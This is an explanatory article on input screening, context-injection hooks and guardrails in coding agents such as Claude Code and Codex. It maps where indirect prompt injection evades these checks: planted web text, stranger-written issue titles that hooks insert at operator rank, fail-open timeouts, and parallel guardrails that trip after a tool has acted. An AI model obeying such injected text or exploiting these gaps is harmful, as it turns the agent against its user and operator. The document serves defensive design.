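# Input screening and added context in AI agents, and their exposure to prompt injection

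## How an agent's prompt is put together, and how instructions get into it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading what they return until the task is complete. The tools may include a file reader, a web search or a command line, so an agent can take actions as well as write text. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way on a programmer's files. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, assembles the text that the model receives, runs the tools and enforces permissions. The model's context is all the text it receives for one response.

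Some harnesses also run extra code, called hooks, at fixed points, such as each time the user submits a prompt. A hook on the prompt can check the text and block it, which is called input screening. It can also add facts the user did not type, such as the time or the name of the project's current branch. This is called context injection, and it is an intended feature. Prompt injection, despite the similar name, is an attack in which the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction.

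### What the context holds

A language model only turns text into more text, and the harness does everything else. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes one pass of the Codex loop. The harness sends text to a server, which converts it into tokens (numbers that stand for words and pieces of words). The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the text it sent before, and sends all of it again. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, divide a coding agent into the same parts, a model, tools and a harness, and stress that the model only proposes actions while the harness performs them.

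Much of the context is in place before the user types anything. In a coding agent it runs roughly in this order:

1. The system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the agent's maker, along with descriptions of the available tools. Codex follows this with a note on its sandbox, the fence around the commands it runs: which folders the agent may write to, and when to ask the user for permission.
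2. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. These sit in the project or in the user's own settings folder, and the harness loads them as guidance on matters like build commands and naming conventions.
3. Environment facts. Codex supplies the working folder and the type of command shell; Claude Code adds the operating system, the current branch and recent changes to the code.
4. The user's words.
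5. Tool results, meaning the contents of files, the output of commands and the text of web pages, which pile up as the work goes on.

The details vary by product. Claude Code, for example, puts the environment facts before the instruction files. It once loaded only CLAUDE.md, but Anthropic now lets AGENTS.md files replace it.

The text a user types can be a very small part of an agent's prompt. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative token counts for a session. Before the user does anything, the context holds 7,850 tokens, including 4,200 for the system prompt, 1,800 for the project's CLAUDE.md and 280 for environment facts. The user's request to fix a login bug adds 45. The agent then reads four files and runs a search, which adds another 7,500 tokens of tool results before it has explained the bug. By then the user's words make up about 0.3% of the context.

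Text that enters the context also tends to stay there. Codex resends the whole conversation on every pass, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the last one. A sentence from a file the agent opened early on is therefore still in the prompt many steps later, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save room.

### One stream of text

The harness uses labels to separate these pieces. In Codex, every item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), which Bolin says shows "how much weight the associated content should have". These roles only loosely reflect who wrote the content. Codex assigns the user role to both instruction files and environment facts, and Anthropic says that Claude Code sends CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt. A rule that a colleague saved in the project last year can therefore reach the model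 under the same label as the request the user just typed.

The labels, moreover, are part of the text. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, write the first prompt of a session as

I₀ = P_sys ⊕ P_sr ⊕ P_user

that is, the system prompt, then the skills and rules from the agent's configuration, then the user's prompt, with ⊕ for joining them end to end. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, describe what becomes of such a prompt. Messages, tool calls and tool outputs all turn into a single sequence of tokens, in which reserved markers show where each message starts and whose it is. Nothing that a user types or a tool fetches can contain a genuine marker. An ordinary program could therefore settle the source of any passage by looking back to the nearest one.

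Language models do not reliably judge a text's role by its label alone. Edelman and colleagues found that every model they tested also relied on other clues, including the passage's style and meaning. For example, a short request resembles a user's message, and a block of structured data resembles a tool's output. In ordinary conversations all the clues agree, so ordinary training gives a model no reason to rely only on the label, the one clue that cannot mislead it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) also concludes that models infer a text's role from signals that outsiders can imitate. Reading labels correctly would not close every gap either, because a harness can itself place outside text at a more trusted level than it deserves. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) examines this fault.

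Databases once had a comparable weakness, which has largely been fixed. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects something like a name, and a carelessly written program runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent protection. A model only predicts the next token and has no internal separation between instructions and data. The NCSC thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed.

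Developers instead train models to follow the more trusted source when instructions conflict. This ranking of sources is called the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's first version, in 2024, had three levels, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) presents a version with four, from most to least trusted: system, developer, user and tool.

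Besides ranking its sources, a model must work out whether a passage contains an instruction at all, which is harder. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues that no message is inherently an instruction or inherently plain information. In its example, an office assistant whose system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation fetches an email. In one setting the email is plain information, but in another the identical email implies a directive to share the details, which conflicts with the system prompt. A filter that examined only the email could not tell the two settings apart.

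*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested how well this training holds by running 32 model configurations five times through 2,688 scenarios, most of which contain a conflict. In a typical scenario, the system prompt forbids a word and the user asks for it, or a tool returns text containing an instruction that the user never gave. On average, the models followed the higher-ranking side in 84.6% of conflicts between system and user, and in 69.6% of conflicts between the user and a tool's output. Models that did well on the first kind of conflict did not always do well on the second. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

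Many of the failures behind these figures are trivial, such as a reply in the wrong language, and several models were better at refusing unauthorised actions than at ignoring trivial instructions. The scenarios also come from a fixed generator rather than an attacker who learns from each attempt. Still, even the best configuration failed in about two of every hundred tests. That rate is good for following guidance, but an access rule that let through two in a hundred forbidden requests would count as broken.

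Claude Code has both kinds of control. Anthropic tells users that the model will try to follow a CLAUDE.md file but may not always comply, whereas the harness enforces the permission settings whatever the model decides. A line in CLAUDE.md asking the agent to leave a folder alone is one more passage in the stream. A setting that denies access to the folder is code, and no wording anywhere in the context changes how it runs. The same goes for the sandbox in Codex: the note in the prompt describes the fence, and software outside the model is the fence. (It only surrounds Codex's own command tool. Tools that the user adds from elsewhere have to bring their own protection.)

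### Who attacks whom

Three kinds of attack exploit this arrangement. People often confuse them because their wording can be similar, but they differ in who the attacker is and whose wishes the attack overrides.

In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's developer, for example by getting a chatbot to swear when the developer trained it not to.

In direct prompt injection, the user works against whoever built the application. For example, a garden centre sets up an assistant to answer questions about plants, and a customer sends a message that gets it to write limericks about football. The garden centre objects to this use, even though the model's developer does not.

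In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read, such as a file, an email or a web page. For example, a user asks for a summary of a page about baking bread, and the page's author has included a line telling AI readers to add a paragraph praising penguins. The summary includes that paragraph, even though the user typed nothing unusual and doesn't know the line exists.

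Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside publicly demonstrated the direct form. Willison traced the weakness to the habit of building prompts by joining strings of text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro with an early study of direct injection, also in 2022, and Greshake and colleagues with introducing the indirect kind in 2023.

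For a coding agent on a programmer's own computer, indirect injection is the main concern, since a programmer has little to gain from hijacking a tool that already follows their instructions. Ma and colleagues therefore trust the user and place the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads. Bouras and colleagues place it in nearly the same position. They trust the user's request, the system prompt and the user's private settings, and distrust everything that comes from the project folder or a command's output. They distrust even AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically as guidance, because anyone who contributes to a project may be able to edit it.

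### What a check on the prompt receives

A prompt hook runs after the user presses Enter and before the model starts work. According to Anthropic's documentation, a prompt hook in Claude Code can block the prompt or add text alongside it, but it cannot rewrite what the user typed.

Two rates describe how well a defence sorts attacks from harmless inputs. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal in a given test. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a screen wrongly flags. Each rate means little without the other, because a screen that blocked every prompt would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Even a 1% false positive rate would stop about ten prompts a day for a team that submits a thousand harmless ones.

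However, both rates apply only to text that is screened. The table shows how text from each source reaches the model, using Claude Code as an example.

| Text | Path to the model | Does a check on the prompt receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the user types or pastes | user → check → context | Yes |
| A file that the user mentions with an @ sign | disk → context | Only the mention, not the contents |
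| System prompt | agent's maker → context | No |
| Instruction files | project or settings folder → context | No |
| Environment facts | harness → context | No |
| Facts that another hook adds | hook → context | No |
| Tool results | file, command or web page → context, after the check has finished | No |

The check therefore screens the input that would carry a jailbreak or a direct injection, while indirect injection mostly enters through the sources in the other rows. In the bread example, the user's request would be innocent, so the check would rightly pass it, and the planted line would arrive a few seconds later as a tool result. Claude Code has separate hooks that can inspect tool calls and their results, but none that can stop an instruction file from loading.

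The row for added facts is easy to overlook because the user, or the user's employer, has usually chosen the hook and trusts it. The hook's code may well deserve that trust, but other people may have written the text it fetches. For example, Anthropic suggests using added context to list the open issues assigned to the user, and on a public project a stranger may have written those issues. Hooks on the same event run in parallel, and each receives the prompt as the user submitted it, so a screening hook cannot check what another hook adds.

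## Claude Code's hooks for checking prompts and adding context

A hook in Claude Code is usually a short script that the user or the user's employer has registered in a settings file. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 points in a session at which a hook can run. A SessionStart hook runs when a session begins or resumes, and it can add context. A UserPromptSubmit hook runs each time a prompt comes in, and it can add context or block the prompt. Claude Code gives the script a description of the event in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Claude Code then acts on what the script prints and on its exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes.

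### One request from start to finish

Suppose a programmer opens a project in Claude Code and types "finish the login page".

1. The session begins, and the SessionStart hook looks up the state of the project. In an example from Anthropic, it reports that the current branch is feat/auth-refactor, that two files have uncommitted changes, and that the active issue is number 4211, "Migrate to OAuth2". The programmer can type while the hook runs, but the model's first response waits for it. A SessionStart hook can add text but cannot stop the session.
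2. The programmer presses Enter. Claude Code passes the prompt to every UserPromptSubmit hook, together with details such as the working folder and the location of the file in which it saves the conversation. A hook can therefore read the earlier conversation too, though the file may lag slightly behind.
3. The hook blocks the prompt or lets it through. It blocks by printing a decision in JSON or by finishing with exit code 2. Claude Code then shows the hook's reason to the programmer, and the model receives neither the prompt nor the reason. To let the prompt through, the hook finishes with exit code 0, and it may print text to add.
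4. The model receives the request with the added text beside it and starts work.

Here is the complete output of a hook that adds the date and the branch, adapted from an example in Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "UserPromptSubmit",
    "additionalContext": "Today is 5 December 2026. The current branch is login-fix."
  }
}
```

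The model receives only the two sentences on the `additionalContext` line. If a developer puts that line outside the inner brackets, Claude Code ignores it without warning. A hook that only adds text can skip the JSON and print the sentences alone. Claude Code already supplies the branch name at the start of a session, but if a programmer switches branches partway through, a hook on the prompt supplies the new name with the next request.

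A developer can have a Claude model check prompts instead of a script that searches for forbidden words. The developer writes a rule in plain English, and Claude Code sends it with the prompt to the model, which decides whether the prompt may proceed. An experimental version starts a small agent that can take up to 50 turns to read the project's files before it decides. Both checks can take account of meaning, which a word search cannot, but they are slower. The model also has to read the text it is checking and, like any language model, may follow instructions in that text.

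### What the check cannot do

A hook that checks prompts cannot rewrite them. If a programmer pastes in an error log that contains a password, the hook cannot remove the password and pass on the rest. It can block the whole prompt and leave the programmer to edit it, or let the prompt through with a note asking the model to disregard the password, but the model would still receive the password with the note. For redaction, Anthropic points developers to the hooks on tool calls, which can change a tool's arguments before it runs and replace its result afterwards.

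The password stays on the programmer's computer even when the prompt is blocked. By default, Claude Code includes the prompt's text at the end of the message announcing the block, and writes that message to the session's transcript. Transcripts are unencrypted text files in a folder under the user's home directory, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A setting called `suppressOriginalPrompt` leaves the prompt out of the message, but the text may still end up in the transcript or the prompt history. The block does keep the password from the main model, which is more urgent, although a check that relies on a model sends the password to that model. To deal with the copies left on the computer, the programmer has to clear the local files or make the copies useless by changing the password.

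Files mentioned with an @ sign leave a different gap. Claude Code inserts their contents while it builds the prompt, without a tool call, so a hook on the file-reading tool does not run, and the prompt hook receives only the file's name. For example, a hook that stops the agent from opening a folder of customer records would not stop a user from adding a record to the context by typing @ and its name. A permission rule that denies reading the folder covers both cases. Alternatively, a team can set an environment variable that turns the insertion off. The model then gets the file's path and has to open the file with a tool, which triggers the hook.

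Saved commands raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A user can store a page of instructions as a skill and run it by typing a short line such as "/deploy staging". The prompt hook receives only this line, not the page of instructions that the model receives.

The prompt hook receives pasted text in full, even when the screen shows only a placeholder. People paste in emails, error reports and forum posts that others wrote, so pasting is one of the few ways an outsider's words reach the hook for checking.

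Another is less obvious. UserPromptSubmit also fires on prompts that nobody has just typed:

- a scheduled task coming due, such as a request to check every hour whether a build has finished;
- a report from a subagent, a second agent that the first one started in the background to do part of the work;
- a message from another Claude Code session.

Anthropic notes that a single session can hold up to 50 scheduled tasks, so these prompts may outnumber the typed ones. This wider reach is partly useful for screening, because a subagent that has read web pages may repeat some of their text in its report, where the hook can inspect it. But the fields Anthropic lists for this event don't identify who or what wrote the prompt. A rule designed for people, such as one that blocks very long prompts, will therefore also apply to a subagent's report, and it may halt an overnight run when nobody is there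 to rephrase the prompt. Anthropic also warns that a hook that starts subagents can cause an infinite loop if those subagents trigger the same hook.

### When the hook breaks

When a check's script crashes or a service it calls goes down, the check either fails open, letting the action go ahead, or fails closed, stopping it.

Prompt hooks in Claude Code fail open by default. A prompt hook has 30 seconds to finish, compared with 600 for hooks on most other events, because the model cannot start until the hook finishes and a stuck hook would freeze the session. If the hook times out, Claude Code cancels it, discards its output and sends the prompt without the added text. It also puts a notice in the transcript with the hook's name and the timeout. The prompt still goes through if the hook's script is missing, so one mistyped path in the settings can disable a screening hook entirely.

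Claude Code blocks a prompt only when the hook script ends with exit code 2. Unix programs conventionally use exit code 1 to report failure, so a developer who follows that convention will write a script that detects forbidden content but never blocks it. Anthropic warns about this in its documentation.

Developers can reverse the default by setting `onFailure` to "block". A timeout, a missing script, an unexpected exit code or garbled output will then block the prompt. The setting works only for hooks that run a command or call a web address. Developers who want a model to judge the prompt, and a failed check to block it, can call the model from inside a command.

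The Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents on the same harness, has a different default. A developer can write the hook as a callback, a function inside their own program. If a callback on the prompt times out, Claude Code blocks the prompt because the callback may be "a policy gate that must not fail open". But Anthropic says that on most events, when a callback raises an error or returns an invalid answer, the action goes ahead and the developer's program receives a warning. Unless the developer has set `onFailure`, the same screening function can therefore block a prompt if it hangs but let it through if it crashes.

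| What goes wrong | Command or web hook | Callback in the Agent SDK |
|---|---|---|
| It takes longer than 30 seconds | Prompt goes through without the added text | Prompt blocked |
| It crashes or returns an invalid answer | Prompt goes through | Prompt goes through, with a warning to the program |
| Either of these, with `onFailure` set to "block" | Prompt blocked | Prompt blocked |

Even with that setting, a prompt goes through if the callback catches its own error and returns an empty answer. Handling errors this way is normally good practice, but Claude Code treats an empty answer as a sign that the hook found no problem.

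Whether a hook should fail open or closed depends on its job. If a hook that adds the date fails open, the model lacks the date for one request, and it can find the date with a command. If it fails closed, a slow disk can lock the programmer out of the agent over a fact they may not have needed. If a hook that screens prompts fails open, the protection disappears just when something has gone wrong, and a busy user may overlook the notice. If it fails closed, an outage at the company's screening service stops work for every programmer who depends on it, and each may wait 30 seconds per attempt before learning of the failure. Scheduled tasks also fail, perhaps unnoticed until the morning.

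Checking prompts and adding context are better done in separate hooks, since each hook has its own `onFailure` setting and time limit, and a single hook would apply the same ones to both jobs. A shorter limit reduces the wait when a service is down but causes more failures when the service is only slow. Checks also add delay when they work normally. A team submitting a thousand prompts a day would spend about 33 minutes of that day waiting on a two-second check.

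### How the added text reaches the model

Claude Code puts a hook's text into a system reminder, a message the harness adds to the conversation. It also uses system reminders for CLAUDE.md files, the list of available skills, and notes that a file has changed on disk. Text from a SessionStart hook goes before the first prompt, while text from a UserPromptSubmit hook goes beside the prompt that triggered it and starts with the hook's name.

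The standard system prompt explains what these reminders are. Developers who build their own agent often replace that prompt and so lose the explanation. Anthropic advises them to add their own, since otherwise their prompt won't indicate that the reminders come from the application rather than the user.

The user does not see the reminder in the chat. To find out what a hook added, they have to open a debug log or record the requests that Claude Code sends to the model. Hiding the reminder keeps the chat tidy when a hook adds the same text to every prompt, but the user, who is best placed to notice a strange addition, will probably not see it.

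Each piece of added text can be up to 10,000 characters long, which is roughly 2,500 tokens of English. Claude Code saves anything longer to a file and gives the model the file's location with a preview of at most the first 2,000 characters. The model can open the file, but Claude Code does not instruct it to. If a hook prints a long list of recent changes followed by an important warning, the model may therefore miss the warning. The limit applies to each hook separately, so five hooks can add up to 50,000 characters in total.

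A pair of tags marks the start and end of a reminder. If a hook's text contains an imitation of either tag, Claude Code replaces the imitation's opening bracket with a code that displays as a bracket but doesn't function as one. This leaves the wording unchanged but prevents text inside the reminder from closing it early and appearing to be outside it.

Added text can also go out of date. Claude Code saves it in the transcript, and when the user resumes a session, it replays the saved text for past prompts instead of running their hooks again. Anthropic's sample text reads "Current branch: release-42. Deploy freeze until Friday." Suppose a hook adds this on a Wednesday and the programmer resumes the session the following Monday, on another branch. The old reminder is still in the conversation, and "Friday" now seems to mean the coming Friday. The hook will run again on the next prompt and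 add the current facts, so the model will receive two conflicting accounts.

Writing the full date in each reminder makes it easier to tell which is newer. SessionStart hooks help too, because they run again whenever a session resumes and can supply the current branch. They also run after compaction, in which Claude Code summarizes a long conversation to save space, and Anthropic suggests using them then to restore details the summary may have lost.

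### Facts and commands

Anthropic advises developers to write added text as statements of fact, such as "The deployment target is production". Text that looks like a system command from outside the conversation can trigger the model's defences against prompt injection. The model may then show the text to the user as suspicious instead of using it.

The advice makes sense because models judge the source of a passage by its style and meaning as well as its labels, as Edelman and colleagues found. A burst of orders in the middle of a conversation looks like an attack even when the user's own employer wrote it, while a plain statement about the project looks like what a harness would normally supply. The defence is useful because it gives the model some chance of catching a bad reminder, though the model sometimes rejects a legitimate one too.

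It is less clear how far a developer should take the advice. Another of Anthropic's examples, a SessionStart hook that runs after compaction, reminds the model to "use Bun, not npm" and to run the tests before committing. These are commands, though mild ones about ordinary project matters. CLAUDE.md files also arrive as system reminders, and Claude Code introduces them with a line telling the model that their instructions override its default behaviour. Commands seem acceptable in a reminder as long as they resemble project guidance, but no published rule defines what counts as project guidance.

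Anthropic gives "The workspace is now read-only" as a suitable message for an agent when its user switches it to a read-only mode. Like a line in CLAUDE.md, the message may lead the model to comply, but it does not enforce the restriction.

### A stranger's words in the operator's channel

Hooks can also add text that wasn't written by the operator, meaning whoever set up the agent and its hooks. Anthropic suggests adding open issues, recent test results and content from an internal service. The SessionStart example above includes the line "Active issue: #4211 Migrate to OAuth2". The operator's script supplied the words "Active issue" and the issue tracker supplied the number, but the title was written by whoever opened the issue, who may be a stranger if the project is public.

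Anthropic gives stricter guidance to people who build their own applications on its models. They should put third-party content only in tool results, never in system prompts or the plain text of a user message, because Anthropic trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions that appear in tool results. They should also keep their own instructions out of tool results, where, Anthropic warns, the model may ignore them or flag them as a possible injection. A hook that prints the operator's text and third-party text in one string puts both where the operator's text belongs, and a prompt hook cannot deliver its text as a tool result.

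If the agent looked up the same issue title itself, it would make a tool call, which a hook could inspect and the user could see. The title would come back as a tool result, where the model expects untrusted text. In auto mode, according to Anthropic, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, and a separate probe scans tool results for suspicious content. When a prompt hook fetches the title instead, there is no tool call to inspect and no tool result to scan. Other prompt hooks do not receive the title, and the chat does not show it.

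Depending on the model, Claude Code places a system reminder inside a user message or sends it as a separate message with the system role. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains that the model treats a system message as coming from the operator and gives it precedence when it conflicts with what the user says. On models that receive reminders as system messages, a stranger's issue title can therefore carry more authority than the user's own request. The instruction hierarchy, which is meant to protect the operator, could then help whoever wrote the title.

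None of these pages measures how often a model obeys text that arrives this way, but several things may limit the harm. Most issue titles are short and contain no instructions. The defences that sometimes lead a model to reject an operator's orders may also lead it to reject a stranger's. If the model is misled, the harness still applies its permission rules to the model's next actions. However, the defences depend on the model's judgement of a passage whose label suggests it can be trusted, and the permission rules only help if someone has made them strict enough.

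The other precautions in the harness do little in this case. Neutralising imitation tags keeps the title inside its reminder, but the whole reminder already has the operator's authority. The advice to write facts applies only to the developer's sentence around the title, because the developer doesn't control the title itself. Claude Code also replays the saved text when a session is resumed, so older sessions will still contain a hostile title after a maintainer corrects it on the tracker.

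The most dependable remedy is to limit what the hook copies. An issue's number, status and opening date come from the tracker's own software, so a stranger cannot write text into them. A hook can add those and leave the agent to fetch the title and description with a tool, so that they arrive as tool results. The agent then has to take an extra step whenever it needs the details, and it may sometimes skip that step. Branch names also need care. The programmer usually chooses them, but someone reviewing an outside contributor's work may be on a branch that the contributor named.

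If the hook has to include outside text, the developer can put it in a separate JSON string and label its source. Anthropic recommends JSON for third-party content because its rules for quotation marks show unambiguously where the content starts and stops. This helps the model distinguish the outside text from the operator's words, but the model may still follow instructions in that text. A developer who can't rely on the model to ignore them should also limit what the agent can access. For example, if the hook copies in titles from a public tracker, the agent that reads them should not have access to the production database password.

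## OpenAI's Agents SDK and Codex, and when their checks run

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents in Python or TypeScript, calls its checks guardrails. An input guardrail does roughly the same job as a screening hook. Claude Code waits for its prompt hooks to finish before the model starts work, but the Agents SDK does not wait for its input guardrails unless the developer configures it to.

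### How an input guardrail stops a run

OpenAI's *Guardrails* sets out three steps:

1. The guardrail receives the same input as the agent.
2. A function that the developer wrote judges the input and returns a result. The result includes a true-or-false value called the tripwire.
3. If the tripwire is true, the SDK raises an exception, an error that halts the run. The developer's program can catch the exception and show the user a refusal.

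The function can search the input for particular words or pass it to a second, cheaper model. OpenAI's example is a customer support agent whose owner doesn't want to pay for an expensive model to do people's maths homework. A small model classifies each message as a homework request or not, and the function triggers the tripwire if it is one.

It is easy to reverse the condition that sets the tripwire. OpenAI's TypeScript sample in *Guardrails* trips when the message is *not* maths homework, so it would let the agent solve a customer's equation but block a question about a late parcel. The sample in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* uses the correct condition. A developer can catch this mistake by testing the guardrail with one message it should block and one it should allow.

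### Parallel and blocking checks

An input guardrail can run in parallel or blocking mode. In parallel mode, the default, the guardrail and the agent start at the same time, and OpenAI warns that the agent may already have used tokens or run tools by the time the tripwire fires. In blocking mode, the agent starts only after the guardrail has passed the input.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a folder of old reports, and a guardrail forbids deletions. The timings here are invented. The guardrail takes 1.5 seconds, and the main model takes 0.8 seconds to request its first tool call. In parallel mode the run goes like this:

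- **0.0 seconds:** The guardrail and the main model both start.
- **0.8 seconds:** The main model requests the deletion, and the SDK runs the tool.
- **0.9 seconds:** The folder is gone.
- **1.5 seconds:** The tripwire fires, and the SDK halts the run.

The user receives a refusal, and the program's log records a blocked request, but the folder is still gone. In blocking mode, the main model would never have started.

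In *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*, GitHub user rach (2025) raised almost exactly this case and proposed making the agent wait for the guardrail. An SDK maintainer replied that the behaviour was intended, because running both at once is much faster when the guardrail finds nothing wrong. The maintainer suggested that developers who wanted the check first run it in their own code before calling the agent. The SDK now has a blocking mode for this.

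In July 2025 another user, adeelmc, reported in *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised* that tools kept running after the tripwire had fired. Two releases in 2026 addressed this kind of fault. Version 0.8.0 cancels the main model's task when a parallel guardrail trips, according to NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.8.0*. Version 0.14.1 stops further tool calls in streamed runs, where the output arrives piece by piece, according to NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1*. Neither release undoes actions the agent completed before the guardrail finished, such as deleting a folder.

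Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, handles parallel checks differently. According to Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the main model may start early, but the framework holds its tool calls until the guardrail finishes. In the example, the model would still request the deletion at 0.8 seconds, and the framework would hold the request until 1.5 seconds and then drop it. Pydantic AI also makes blocking the default.

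The table compares the three designs using the same invented timings. It assumes a permitted request also needs its first tool at 0.8 seconds and would take 6 seconds without any check.

| | Agents SDK, parallel | Agents SDK, blocking | Pydantic AI, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden request: is the folder deleted? | Yes | No | No |
| Forbidden request: does the main model use tokens? | Yes | No | Yes |
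| Permitted request: total time | 6.0 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 6.7 seconds |

Holding back only the tools loses some speed but removes the main danger. In the Agents SDK, a developer has to choose between the options in the first two columns. OpenAI recommends blocking mode where starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel mode where speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. Parallel mode is reasonable for the homework check, where a mistake wastes a few tokens, but it is a poor default for an agent that can delete files or send email.

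A word search finishes in milliseconds, so blocking mode adds no noticeable delay. A careful check by a second model takes longer, which makes blocking mode more annoying for users. It also makes parallel mode more dangerous, because the agent has more time to act before the check finishes.

### What the first check misses

Even a blocking guardrail checks only the start of a run. In a system with several agents, one agent can pass the conversation to another, which the SDK calls a handoff. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain. If a shop's reception agent hands refund requests to a refund agent, an input guardrail attached to the refund agent never runs for customers who arrive through reception.

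Tool results also bypass the SDK's input guardrails. To check them, a developer can attach a tool guardrail to a particular tool, and it runs every time an agent calls that tool. A tool guardrail can check the arguments before the tool runs and reject the call. It can also inspect the result afterwards and replace it with a message. OpenAI's sample looks for "sk-", the start of a common type of secret key, in both the arguments and the result.

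However, tool guardrails only work on function tools, the ones developers write themselves. The Python version of *Guardrails* lists what they leave out:

- tools that OpenAI hosts, including web search, file search and the code interpreter;
- built-in tools that act on a computer, including the command shell and the file editor;
- the handoff itself.

The SDK's guardrails on function tools don't cover web search or the shell. Web search probably brings in more text by strangers than any tool a developer would write, and the shell can do more damage than most tools. A developer can bring web search results under a guardrail by putting the search inside a function tool, but then has to build and maintain that tool.

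Developers can reduce some of the remaining risk by requiring approval for a tool. The run then pauses before the tool acts and waits for a person or a policy to decide. This works after a handoff and inside nested agents, and OpenAI recommends it for shell commands, cancellations and edits. In the folder example, it would have saved the reports even in parallel mode if the person had said no. Approval doesn't stop hostile text from reaching the model, but it gives someone a chance to notice what the model tries to do as a result.

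OpenAI also publishes a separate Guardrails library with a ready-made agent class. The class checks for prompt injection before and after each tool call, while most of its other checks run only on the agent's input and output. Checking around tool calls is better for catching indirect injection, though the result still depends on how well the detector works.

Other companies document the same gap. Pydantic AI's input guardrail checks only the user's prompt, on the first request to the model. Pydantic says the guardrail does not screen tool results, reports from subagents or messages from other agents as prompts. It also treats any conversation history that the developer's program passes in as trusted, so a program that accepts this history from a user's browser has to clean it first. Pydantic has separate guardrails for tool calls and results, but the developer has to add them.

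Amazon's cloud business, AWS, treats this gap as the mark of a beginner. AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* ranks organisations on five levels of maturity:

| Level | What the organisation checks |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Direct user messages at most. It trusts tool results, retrieved pages, messages between agents and stored memories. |
| 2. Emerging | Mostly user messages and the replies to them. Coverage of tool results and messages between agents is patchy. |
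| 3. Defined | Every kind of input has its own control, and every outgoing path has a filter. |
| 4. Proactive | As level 3, with regular tuning against labelled samples from real use and tamper-evident records of each decision. |
| 5. Optimized | Tuning runs on a schedule and draws on signs of real attacks. Agents retrieve content only from approved sources. |

An application whose only protection is an input guardrail is at level 1, however good that guardrail is. AWS lists uneven coverage first among the common problems and says, without giving figures, that the neglected inputs are the most commonly targeted. AWS also defines several of the levels partly by the use of its own products, so the scale is a design guide and, to some extent, marketing. The levels measure coverage and upkeep more than accuracy, so an organisation could reach level 3 with a weak detector on every input.

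### Codex's prompt hook

Codex uses hooks much like Claude Code's. OpenAI added one for prompts in March 2026, called UserPromptSubmit as in Claude Code. Codex's hooks left testing on 14 May, according to Daniel Vaughan's independent guide, *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* (2026). By late August there were twelve kinds, according to his *Codex CLI v0.150.0* (2026).

OpenAI's *Hooks*, as it stood in May 2026, describes a Codex prompt hook that can block a prompt or add text in the same way as Claude Code's. The hook receives the prompt and details such as the working folder, the model's name and the permission mode. Codex has no documented way for this hook to rewrite a prompt, though a hook on a tool call can rewrite the command before it runs.

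A blocked prompt also stays out of the conversation history. Eternal (2026) gives this as one of the hook's purposes in *userpromptsubmit*, the message that accompanied the new code. Codex resends the whole conversation on every pass, so if a blocked prompt containing a password remained in the history, the model would receive the password with the next harmless request.

The block does not keep the password from other hooks. Codex starts all the hooks for an event at the same time, so one hook cannot stop another from starting. OpenAI suggests using hooks to scan prompts for secret keys and to send conversations to a logging service. If a team does both on the same event, the logging hook also receives the key and may send it elsewhere before the scan finishes.

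A developer who copies a setup from Claude Code to Codex may also end up with less protection. According to the May documentation, Codex runs only command hooks. It accepts hooks that ask a model to judge the prompt in its configuration, but skips them. Codex's default time limit is 600 seconds, compared with 30 for prompt hooks in Claude Code. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Hooks* (2026), written in April, reports that hooks fail open when they crash, time out or return invalid output. A screening hook that hangs could therefore delay a prompt for ten minutes and then let it through.

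Codex asks users to review each hook before it first runs and again whenever its definition changes, and skips the hook until they do. This protects users from a hook that someone else has altered, but a legitimate update to a screening hook also turns the screening off until each user approves it. Codex prints a warning at startup. Companies can avoid the problem by installing managed hooks, which users do not have to approve and can't switch off from Codex's hook menu.

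Codex's hooks on tool calls have gaps similar to those in the Agents SDK. As of May, they did not cover web search and caught only simple shell commands. OpenAI calls the hook that runs before a tool "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because the model can often do the same work in another way.

### The rank of added text

Codex used to put text added by a hook in a user message. Since the March change, it has put that text in a developer message, which ranks above user messages in OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. Codex still gives instruction files such as AGENTS.md the user role, so text added by a hook now outranks both those files and what the programmer types.

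A developer message's higher rank is useful when the operator's rule conflicts with the user's request. Suppose a hook adds "Deployments are frozen until 11 December" and a programmer asks the agent to deploy. If both arrived as user messages, the model might reasonably follow the newer or more insistent one. If the hook's text arrives as a developer message, the model should follow it and not deploy.

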